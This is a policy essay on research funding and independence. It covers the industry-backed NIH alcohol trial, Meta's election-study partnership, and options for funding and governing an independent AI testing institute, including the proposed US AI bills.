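The companies then examined the plan closely. Mitchell and colleagues studied emails that the NIH's inquiry had made public and counted 14 topics that the companies discussed, including the number of participants, the choice of countries and how the researchers would communicate bad results. An executive asked whether a narrower age range might be better. Carlsberg suggested trial centres in Russia, China and Denmark. A centre opened in Copenhagen but none opened in Russia or China, so the researchers did not adopt every suggestion.

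In the December 2014 call, a representative of the drinks company Suntory asked whether the researchers would publish disappointing results. Mukamal said they would, but added that they were not enrolling people at high risk of breast cancer, according to Rabin's *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking*.

The companies could decide whom to pay, so they did not have to change anybody's mind. Gunzerath said the companies would have refused to fund the trial if they had disliked the research team, and that it was no secret that Mukamal already thought moderate drinking was good for people. Researchers who expected the opposite result would have had little chance of getting industry money.

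They would also have struggled to win the grant, because the NIAAA's request for funding restricted the award to applicants with "unique" resources and mentioned Mukamal by name.

Some NIAAA staff hid the talks from people who might have stopped them. One email from June 2013 said that a senior official "knows NOTHING about the possible funding source" and should not be told. According to MDedge, the NIH's inquiry found that staff appeared to have kept the foundation uninformed too. Without that knowledge, the foundation could not enforce a separation that its partner had already breached.

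### A trial that could miss the harm

The trial's main measure combined several heart problems but left out heart failure, which drinking can cause. The trial was also too small and too short to provide much evidence about cancer.

A rough calculation shows that the trial could not have detected a 10% rise in breast cancer. If half of the 7,800 participants were women, split evenly between the two groups, 1,950 women would drink and 1,950 would not. At a rate of 3.5 cases per 1,000 women a year, the non-drinkers would have about 41 cases in six years. If a daily drink raised the risk by 10%, the drinkers would have about 45. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 in either direction, which would hide the four extra cases. Even those four might not have appeared in time, because alcohol-related cancers can take decades to develop.

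The scientists knew about this limit. In 2016 they told grant reviewers that the study was "not powered to identify negative health effects". A year earlier, Mukamal and NIAAA staff had edited an email to an industry group to say that one important finding "will be showing that moderate drinking is safe". The trial couldn't show that, because it couldn't detect most harms. The difference between what the scientists told the reviewers and what they told the industry is probably the clearest sign of bias in the affair.

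Some of the design choices that critics disliked had good reasons. The trial excluded people with a history of addiction or liver disease because telling them to drink every day would have been unethical. But the exclusions removed many of the people whom alcohol was most likely to hurt. Richard Saitz of Boston University predicted that the public would still assume any benefit applied to everyone.

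Mukamal said in a statement to Healio that the sponsors had no input into the trial's design and no contact with study staff about the trial after it began. He also said it was large enough to measure deaths, heart disease and diabetes, and had methods for recording cancer and heart failure. Three scientific panels and ten ethics boards had approved it. The emails contradict his claim about input, at least for the planning stage. The approvals fit the Cochrane finding that standard checks can miss a sponsor's influence, since reviewers normally judge a plan without knowing who helped to write it.

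### What the inquiry established

Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, ordered an inquiry in March 2018, after the New York Times reported on the meetings. Investigators found that NIAAA staff had "effectively steered funding" to Mukamal, and that the contacts with industry seemed intended to tilt the study towards finding a benefit. New expert reviewers found the design too weak to justify going ahead, even leaving aside those contacts. Collins ended the trial in June and called the secrecy "a flashing neon" sign (Begley and Joseph, 2018, *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*). By then the trial had enrolled 105 people and spent $15.8 million.

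There is strong evidence that the competition was unfair, contacts were hidden and the design was lopsided, but none that data were falsified. The trial ended before it could produce a misleading result.

It is harder to say how much the money changed the design. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* points out that the NIAAA had believed in the benefits of moderate drinking since at least 1992 and that its scientists sincerely wanted a trial to settle the argument. They might have designed a similar trial with public money. But a public funder could have insisted on including sceptics or enrolling more people, and the drinks companies had no reason to ask for either.

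There is weaker evidence that industry funding has biased alcohol research more widely. McCambridge and Hartwell (2014), in *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol*, compared long-term studies with and without possible industry funding. They found no sign that the funding affected results on heart disease or overall deaths, but they did for strokes. Studies with possible industry funding found 12% fewer strokes among drinkers, while the others found 7% more. The 7% increase could have been chance, but the difference between the two groups of studies probably wasn't. According to *The emperor has no clothes*, a later analysis of research reviews found that all those with links to industry funding reported benefits from low-dose drinking, while the rest of the literature was mixed. A company may therefore gain more influence by supporting people who summarise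 the evidence than by supporting those who collect it.

The companies also benefited from the trial regardless of its results, because they used their contacts at the NIAAA to discuss dietary guidelines and complain about other research, including a grant to study the effects of privatising liquor sales. An AI company that funds an institute could likewise hear early about awkward studies and lobby against them.

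In December 2018 the NIH issued stricter rules on outside funding. Staff must now consider the donor's mission, the size of the gift and the risk to the agency's reputation. These rules would probably have raised doubts about the drinks companies' money. The NIH would address the trial's central failure more directly by recording every contact with possible donors before a grant competition and publishing the record when the competition opens. The Health Effects Institute also lets sponsors comment before it chooses studies, but its staff do not have to persuade a car maker to pay for each one.

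### Better rules at Meta

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of 17 academics, who worked with researchers at the company.

Meta covered the research costs, but the academics accepted no pay or research funding from the company. The lead academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Meta could check drafts for breaches of privacy and other legal duties, but could not block a paper because it disliked the findings. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before they saw the results, so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome measure or look for a more flattering one.

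These rules address several of the problems in the alcohol trial. The academics did not need to please Meta to get paid, and a registered plan shows readers which harms the researchers planned to measure. At least one published result was awkward for Meta. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) used data on 208 million American users and found that most of the material Meta's fact-checking partners had identified as false circulated among an overwhelmingly conservative audience, with nothing similar on the left.

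*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) describes one of the main experiments, which tested the algorithms that choose the posts each Facebook and Instagram user sees. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months from late September 2020, the researchers gave a random selection of them a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithm.

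People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, though they saw less abusive language. Surveys found no significant change in their polarisation, political knowledge or other main political attitudes.

This is good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little to that person's politics. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if everybody's feed changed, or of the effects of ten years on Facebook. When the first papers appeared in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to research finding little evidence that the platforms' main features alone cause harmful polarisation. A three-month experiment could not support so broad a conclusion, and the rules did not limit what Meta could say about the results.

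### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the project as an independent observer. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other partnerships should copy the arrangement. He argued that the academics were independent only because Meta had allowed them to be.

Only Meta's staff could work with the raw data, so the academics depended on them to extract and process it correctly. Meta also influenced which studies went ahead first by how it presented the choices. Outsiders could not ask about features of Meta's systems that they did not know existed, and Meta had little incentive to point them out. Wagner did not report that Meta had suppressed or altered a finding.

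### What changed during the experiment

A later dispute showed why this dependence matters. After the election on 3 November 2020, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about electoral fraud. More than half of the experiment by Guess and colleagues took place after election day. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency changes had reduced the misinformation seen by users who kept the usual algorithm, and that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for this.

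This could mislead readers even if every number in the experiment is correct. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 in every 100 posts normally come from untrustworthy sources under the algorithm, and 4 in 100 with a chronological feed. If emergency measures cut the algorithm's figure to 3 and leave the chronological feed's unchanged, an experiment in that period will make the algorithm look better than the chronological feed, although it is normally slightly worse.

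Guess and colleagues replied that they had already warned in their paper that a different algorithm might have produced different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures at the time. Both replies are reasonable, and the press did report on the changes in 2020, but a list of what changed and when would have been much more useful to readers than a general warning.

The criticism mainly concerns how much misinformation people saw. It does not show that the usual algorithm makes people more polarised, and there is no evidence that Meta changed the algorithm to improve the study's results. Meta had an obvious, public reason to change it, since false claims of fraud were spreading quickly.

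The same thing could happen in an AI test without any bad intent. Suppose an institute spends two months testing the email assistant from the earlier example, and the developer adds an emergency filter halfway through because of a real attack. The average failure rate would describe neither the old product nor the new one. A rule against vetoes would not prevent this, because nobody would have vetoed anything. The institute could instead ask the developer to keep a frozen copy for the test, or to supply a dated record of every change, including changes to filters outside the model.

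### Evidence and suspicion in AI research

AI safety seems to have no equivalent of the Cochrane review. One would be difficult to produce because it would need many independent studies to compare with the companies' own, and very few exist for unreleased models. The available research deals more with who does AI research than with whether funding changes the findings.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, traced careers through a database of about 786,000 papers published since 2000. They found a growing net movement of researchers from universities to companies. Researchers with more influential work and specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, were more likely to move. After the move, researchers' citations rose at first but declined as they spent longer in industry. These findings support the worry that universities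 are losing the people best able to check companies' claims. They do not show that researchers soften their conclusions after they move, and the data predate today's AI industry.

Jurowetzki and colleagues also recount the best-known dispute over a company's control of AI research. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while she said Google had fired her. The disagreement over the paper is well documented, but Gebru was an employee, and a company has much more power over its employees than over a university scientist with a grant.

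More recently, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17 of them, mostly about research with human participants. A policy manager at a non-profit complained that much of the evidence comes from companies that want their models to look robust, and that people trust it because those companies employ the best scientists. Other interviewees also doubted the neutrality or rigour of company research. But only one of the 17 worked in industry, and none of the accounts describes a sponsor changing a result, so the interviews are good evidence that researchers distrust company research but weak evidence that the research is biased.

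The distrust also has drawbacks. One academic interviewee wanted companies to work more like universities, because companies have data from real use on a scale that academics can't match. If researchers refused all company involvement, they would lose that data, and the companies would go on studying it alone. Another interviewee suspected that people in AI safety were prejudiced against university research, which would mean that academics, like company scientists, have their work dismissed because of where it comes from.

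Bo and colleagues argue that calls for technical proposals discourage people who study AI's effects on users from applying, and they give Britain's Alignment Project as an example. There is no sign that the fund's corporate sponsors asked for its technical focus, but a sponsor could narrow a programme this way without leaving evidence in any individual study. Outsiders could check for such influence if the fund published its sponsors' comments on each draft call for proposals.

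If AI safety researchers registered their studies in advance and recorded who paid, who supplied the model and who analysed the data, somebody could eventually repeat Cochrane's comparison in AI safety. The record should include unfinished studies, because the published results would otherwise not show when a company had withdrawn its model halfway through.

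## Proposals for a permanent institute: appropriation, levy or endowment

The drinks companies could have stopped the alcohol trial by withdrawing their money, and Meta could have stopped the election study by withdrawing its data. The detailed proposals for a permanent AI institute mainly address the risk that funders withdraw their money. They would have Congress fund the institute, pool yearly payments from AI companies, or ask those companies for a single irrevocable gift.

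None of these plans includes a levy on AI companies. Britain has charged gambling companies a levy since April 2025, partly to fund research into gambling harm, and the levy's early record shows which problems this kind of funding can and can't fix.

### A bigger centre in the Commerce Department

The least radical plan would enlarge the centre that already tests AI models for the US government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that this would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, for a five-year total of $490 million to $1.05 billion. The centre now gets $10 million a year. Even the lowest estimate of the annual cost is less than Britain spends on its institute.

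Congress would provide the money, preferably for several years at a time. If it gave too little, a new non-profit foundation could raise private donations for NIST, the centre's parent agency. The drinks companies gave money to the alcohol trial through a foundation of that kind, so the new one would need strict rules about donors.

The centre would get its own secure computers, because some tests require a model's weights. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But the computers would have to withstand an attack by a hostile government. The Federation of American Scientists warns that if the centre held weights without such a facility, the risk of theft would be unacceptable. Companies would still provide their models voluntarily. The White House would study whether the centre needs legal powers to demand models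 or incident reports, and report to Congress.

The plan would by law make the centre's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and let the director put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing. Urgent findings would reach the right people quickly, but this closeness to the president is also the plan's greatest weakness. The administration already controls the centre's mission and leadership, and has reportedly stopped it from publishing some results. The plan would not protect the director from dismissal or require the centre to publish its tests. The Government Accountability Office would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would study its scientific rigour, but an administration could suppress a report long before either finished.

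### A laboratory outside the civil service

More money would not fully solve the centre's hiring problem, because federal rules cap what it can pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap.

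Under this second plan, the Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that an outside organisation runs for a government agency. One example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. Staff of these laboratories are not civil servants, so the operator can compete better with industry to hire them.

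A small version of the AI laboratory, with dozens of staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The plan compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence laboratory with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Congress would have to keep funding the laboratory. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to set up, so the models that prompted this one would probably be out of date by the time it opened.

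Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists recommend that the sponsor choose the objectives and let the laboratory decide how to reach them. For example, the Commerce Department might ask for a test of prompt injection in email assistants and leave the laboratory to design the attacks. But the Energy Department drew complaints of micromanagement when it tightened oversight of its own laboratories. Critics have also faulted agencies for renewing operators' contracts without seriously considering alternatives.

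The laboratory would work with companies on testing standards and could do much of its research on models that others had already trained. The plan does not give it the right to see unreleased models.

The laboratory's mission raises a harder problem, because it would support American AI exports as well as test American AI. According to the plan, trustworthy tests make products easier to sell abroad. This may be true over ten years, but it would do little to help an official trying to close a sale next month if the laboratory finds a serious flaw. The existing centre has a similar conflict of interest, and moving the scientists to a contractor's payroll would not remove it.

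### A gift that donors cannot take back

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), Scott Wallsten, president of the Washington think tank Technology Policy Institute, proposes a much smaller institute, independent of both government and universities. The new institute would have 14 resident scholars and spend about $12 million a year. AI companies would give it a $250 million endowment, from which it could draw 5%, or $12.5 million, each year.

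The gift would be irrevocable, and donors would get no seats on the board and no veto over research. Trustees would join at different times, so nobody could replace the whole board at once. The scholars would choose their own projects within a set of guiding questions, such as whether companies' safety policies restrain them. They would work away from Washington to keep some distance from the people they study.

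Wallsten does not want the institute to have access to companies' models. He points out that the strategists who developed the theory of nuclear deterrence at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s did not need enriched uranium, and that an institute that relies on companies' goodwill tends to avoid upsetting them. His institute would not need access because it would study only questions that outsiders can answer. It could judge whether a company had kept its promises, but it could not build a test for prompt injection and keep it current. It would therefore not be a translational institute, although a translational institute could use the same kind of endowment.

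Wallsten raises several objections to the plan. Regulation might favour large companies, existing bodies might do the work better, and AI may be too varied a problem for any one institute. The strongest objection to the endowment itself is that nobody may provide it. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico that Wallsten takes as a model, hoped for a $300 million endowment. Forty years later, the institute runs on $9 million to $11 million a year and often has a deficit.

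The detailed budget for the AI institute assumes no endowment income. The institute would combine donations, government grants and company membership fees with whatever endowment income is available. Companies could then threaten to stop paying, which the endowment was meant to prevent. The institute would also be raising funds during its first two years of research, and asking a company for $100 million would give it a reason to soften its criticism of that company's safety policy.

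An irrevocable gift may not end an institute's relationship with its donor. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and added $150 million in 2022. Meta could not reclaim the first gift, but the second suggests that the board still benefited from Meta's goodwill.

### One pot for all the assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, by Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie (2025), proposes that AI companies set up an AI Assessment Fund before a disaster happens. They cite as a precedent the association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It grew into the TÜV system, which now certifies cars and medical devices.

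An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide which assessors were qualified, choose and pay them, and approve their methods. Assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period, and could use a protected channel to report interference. They would examine models in secure computing environments. Anthropic could no longer choose and pay its own evaluator, as it now does with Accenture.

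Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on top companies' spending in 2025. If companies together spent $200 billion a year, the fund would receive $100 million a year. The fund would grow with the industry, but the formula would undercharge a developer that rents its computers instead of building data centres. Counting rent as well would be fairer.

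The fund's main weakness is that payment is voluntary. The fund could threaten to punish a company that retaliated against an assessor, but the company could respond by leaving and withdrawing its models. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, would provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together. This is a practical way to begin, but it would give the companies a large say in the rules for their own assessment. Koivula and Tlaie expect insurance discounts and stricter liability laws to give companies a reason to stay in the long run.

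### Britain makes gambling companies pay

British gambling companies used to have a similar freedom. They had to contribute to research, education and treatment for gambling harms, but their regulator, the Gambling Commission, let them choose the amount. Researchers often applied for grants from charities such as GambleAware, which depended on this money.

The UK government's *Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* replaced these contributions with a compulsory levy on 6 April 2025. The Gambling Act 2005 had already given ministers the power to do this without a new act of Parliament, but they took about twenty years to use it.

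Most companies pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* gives these rates:

| Rate | Who pays it |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | Most online operators, and makers of gambling software |
| 0.5% | Casinos and betting shops |
| 0.2% | Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls and adult gaming centres |
| 0.1% | Family entertainment centres, pool betting companies and makers of gambling machines |

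An online casino with a yield of £500 million therefore owes £5.5 million, and a betting shop with a yield of £1 million owes £5,000. The rates reflect differences in running costs and in the harm that each kind of gambling does. Small bookmakers still felt badly treated. Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators* reported that they had asked for different terms from those given to the big companies and been refused. The levy is still easier on small firms than SEMATECH's dues, which had a minimum of $1 million.

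The government expected about £100 million a year. In December 2025 the minister Ian Murray (2025) told Parliament that the first year had raised just under £120 million. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

### Who spends the research money

The Gambling Commission collects the levy and keeps a small part of the research share. The rest of that share goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, which awards grants after peer review. The research share was worth £22.1 million in 2025–26, according to UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. The UK government promised that the industry would have no say in how the levy was spent.

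In June 2025, UKRI invited bids for a £10 million centre to coordinate gambling research. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reported that applicants had to form partnerships outside universities and that "industry" was one of the options. By August, critics were accusing UKRI of letting the gambling industry back into research. Researchers complained to the British Medical Journal that the policies "will not protect the research process" from companies' influence, according to Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy*.

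The choice of topics also drew criticism. Will Prochaska, who directs the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, said companies had always been comfortable with studies that trace addiction to the gambler's own background or brain, but were less keen on studies of advertising and addictive products. UKRI replied that its programme would cover both.

By 19 August, UKRI had revised the details seven times. It said contact with gambling companies was never compulsory and its definition of industry covered businesses of every kind. It also required researchers to get advance approval for any exception to its limits on working with the gambling industry. The first version looks more like carelessness than a favour to the industry, but it shows that a levy can take away companies' control over the money without keeping them out of the research.

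Some academics proposed barring anyone who had taken money from the gambling industry, or from charities it supported, in the previous three to five years. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, answered that it was hard to think of a gambling researcher who had never had money from GambleAware. AI safety would face the same difficulty, because many of its researchers have worked for AI companies or used computing that those companies donated.

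The criticism seems to have had some effect. UKRI now describes the centre, led by four universities, as free from industry involvement. In September 2026, UKRI also opened an £18 million competition for research teams, offering up to £2 million per project, according to its *Gambling harms research grants*.

The change of system was hard on the charities that provide prevention and treatment. Applicants for prevention money in England heard the results 13 days before the funding year began, according to Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout*. The government offered three-month grants to organisations that had lost their old funding and won none from the levy, as DCMS's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund* explains. GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026) summarises its parting complaints,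 which included late decisions and the lack of a national strategy. GambleAware was not a neutral judge of the system that was replacing it, but the late decisions did real damage. An AI institute that moved from donations to a levy should keep the donations until the new money arrives.

### Raising $100 million a year

Suppose an AI institute costs $100 million a year, split equally between government and industry. If one company supplies 40% of industry's half, it pays $20 million a year. The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives.

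| Source of money | What companies pay | If the largest company wants to leave | Who else can cut the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress alone | Nothing | No direct effect | Congress, at each new budget |
| Congress and voluntary payments | $50 million a year | The institute loses $20 million | Congress and the other companies |
| Congress and a levy | $50 million a year | The company still has to pay | Congress, through the budget or by changing the levy |
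| Endowment paying out 4% | $2.5 billion, once | No effect after the gift | Nobody, but markets can fall |

The voluntary arrangement can be even more fragile than the table suggests. If the government only matches what industry gives, as partners in several older institutes have done, the institute also loses $20 million of public money when the company leaves. Its budget then falls by two-fifths, to $60 million, although the company supplied only a fifth of it. The government could avoid this by promising a fixed $50 million whatever the companies do. Requiring companies to give two years' notice before leaving, as SEMATECH did, would give the institute time to find another donor.

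Under a levy, no single company could make this threat. If the companies together sold $50 billion of AI services a year, a 0.1% levy would cover industry's half. They could still lobby jointly for a lower rate or repeal. The levy would also be harder to set up than Britain's levy on gambling companies, which all need a licence, so the regulator already knows whom to bill. The United States has no such register of AI developers.

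A levy also would not protect the institute from political control. Britain's levy goes to public bodies that the government directs, and an American levy could go to a centre whose mission changes with each administration. Congress could limit this control by fixing the institute's share of the levy in law and paying it to an independent board.

The endowment is expensive because the institute spends only a small part of it each year. If investments earn 7% and prices rise by 3%, the trustees can spend about 4% a year without the fund losing value after inflation. The company that would have given $20 million a year must instead give $500 million at the start. Spending 5%, as in Wallsten's plan, reduces the endowment needed from $2.5 billion to $2 billion but leaves less room for bad years. If markets fall by a fifth, a $2.5 billion endowment shrinks to $2 billion and its 4% payout falls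 from $100 million to $80 million. The institute would lose the same amount if the largest company left the voluntary scheme, though trustees can soften the fall in the payout by basing it on the endowment's average value over several years.

A trust with a fixed life would cost much less than a permanent endowment. To spend $100 million a year in today's money for ten years, the institute would need about $810 million, if the unspent money earned 4% a year above inflation. Nobody knows what AI testing will involve in 2040, so a ten-year trust is easier to defend than a permanent one. It would also give the institute a deadline for proving its worth, but staff would start looking for new donors or other jobs well before the ten years ended.

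### Would companies still cooperate?

Companies can cooperate with an institute without funding it. Five AI companies have agreed to let the US centre test their models, though taxpayers fund the centre. The companies get a credible outside test and stay on good terms with a government that buys their products. They could become less willing to cooperate if they thought the centre would pass what it learned to a regulator.

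Companies that pay voluntarily have an extra reason to help, since they want something useful for their money. SEMATECH's members, for example, sent engineers as well as dues. Companies that paid into a pooled fund for assessments would probably help too, until one expected a bad result and hired its own assessor instead.

A levy could weaken cooperation a little. A company that owes $20 million whatever it does gains nothing by adding engineers or incident reports, and may feel it has already done its share. But its rivals have to pay too, so it can't complain that they benefit for free. Britain's experience is not much help here, because UKRI can fund a lot of useful research while keeping gambling companies at a distance, but an institute that tests unreleased AI models can't work without their developers.

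The law could offer a rebate on the levy to companies that give the institute access to their models. For example, a company that owes $20 million might get $5 million back for supplying each new model 30 days before release. Congress would have to fix the amount and the conditions so that the institute couldn't use rebates to reward companies it favors. A legal duty to provide access would work better, because $5 million is very little to a company that spends billions on a model.

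A company could give the institute a $500 million endowment, enjoy the publicity and then refuse to share its next model. The endowment would let the institute criticise the refusal without losing money, but criticism might not get it the model. An endowment therefore suits Wallsten's scholars, who work from public evidence, better than it suits a testing institute.

### The bills before Congress

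Congress has shown more interest in regulating AI developers than in founding a research institute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had yet reached the House floor. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced models, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

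| Proposal | Who would test the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards and allow limits on how fast models improve |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

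The SAFE AI Act would give the government the best access to models. Its sponsors announced their plans on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a draft followed. Evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, but under the Act it could not end a government evaluator's access.

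A translational institute needs the legal right to turn what it learns inside companies into public tests, as well as the access a regulator would have. For example, an evaluator inside one company might discover a new way to hijack email assistants. Other developers, and the hospitals and banks that use the assistants, would benefit only if the evaluator were allowed to publish a test for it.

The other two proposals rely on outside testers. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, also included independent audits, along with incident reporting and duties that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If developers choose and pay the testers under either proposal, the testers will have a reason to please them. Congress could add a pooled fund like Koivula and Tlaie's and make payment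 compulsory. The MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model, which would also create the register of developers that a levy needs.

Hashim and colleagues mention no budget, levy or endowment in any of the three proposals. Even if one passed, Congress would normally have to fund the new regulator through a separate spending bill. Funding could quickly become a problem under the SAFE AI Act. If the government placed six evaluators in each of five companies, at $300,000 a year each including overheads, it would spend $9 million a year, nearly the whole budget of the present centre.

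Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The White House is moving faster. Its SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Developers that hire their own auditors before a pooled fund exists may be reluctant to give up choosing their auditors later.

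Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Jay Obernolte, the Republican representative who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, though its sponsor, Lori Trahan, says they are still talking. The current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will almost certainly have to start again in the next one, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control.

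A narrower law might be easier to pass. The Federation of American Scientists notes that members of both parties have introduced legislation in both chambers to establish the existing centre in law. A commerce secretary could then no longer abolish it by announcement, but the legislation would not secure the centre's budget or its access to models.
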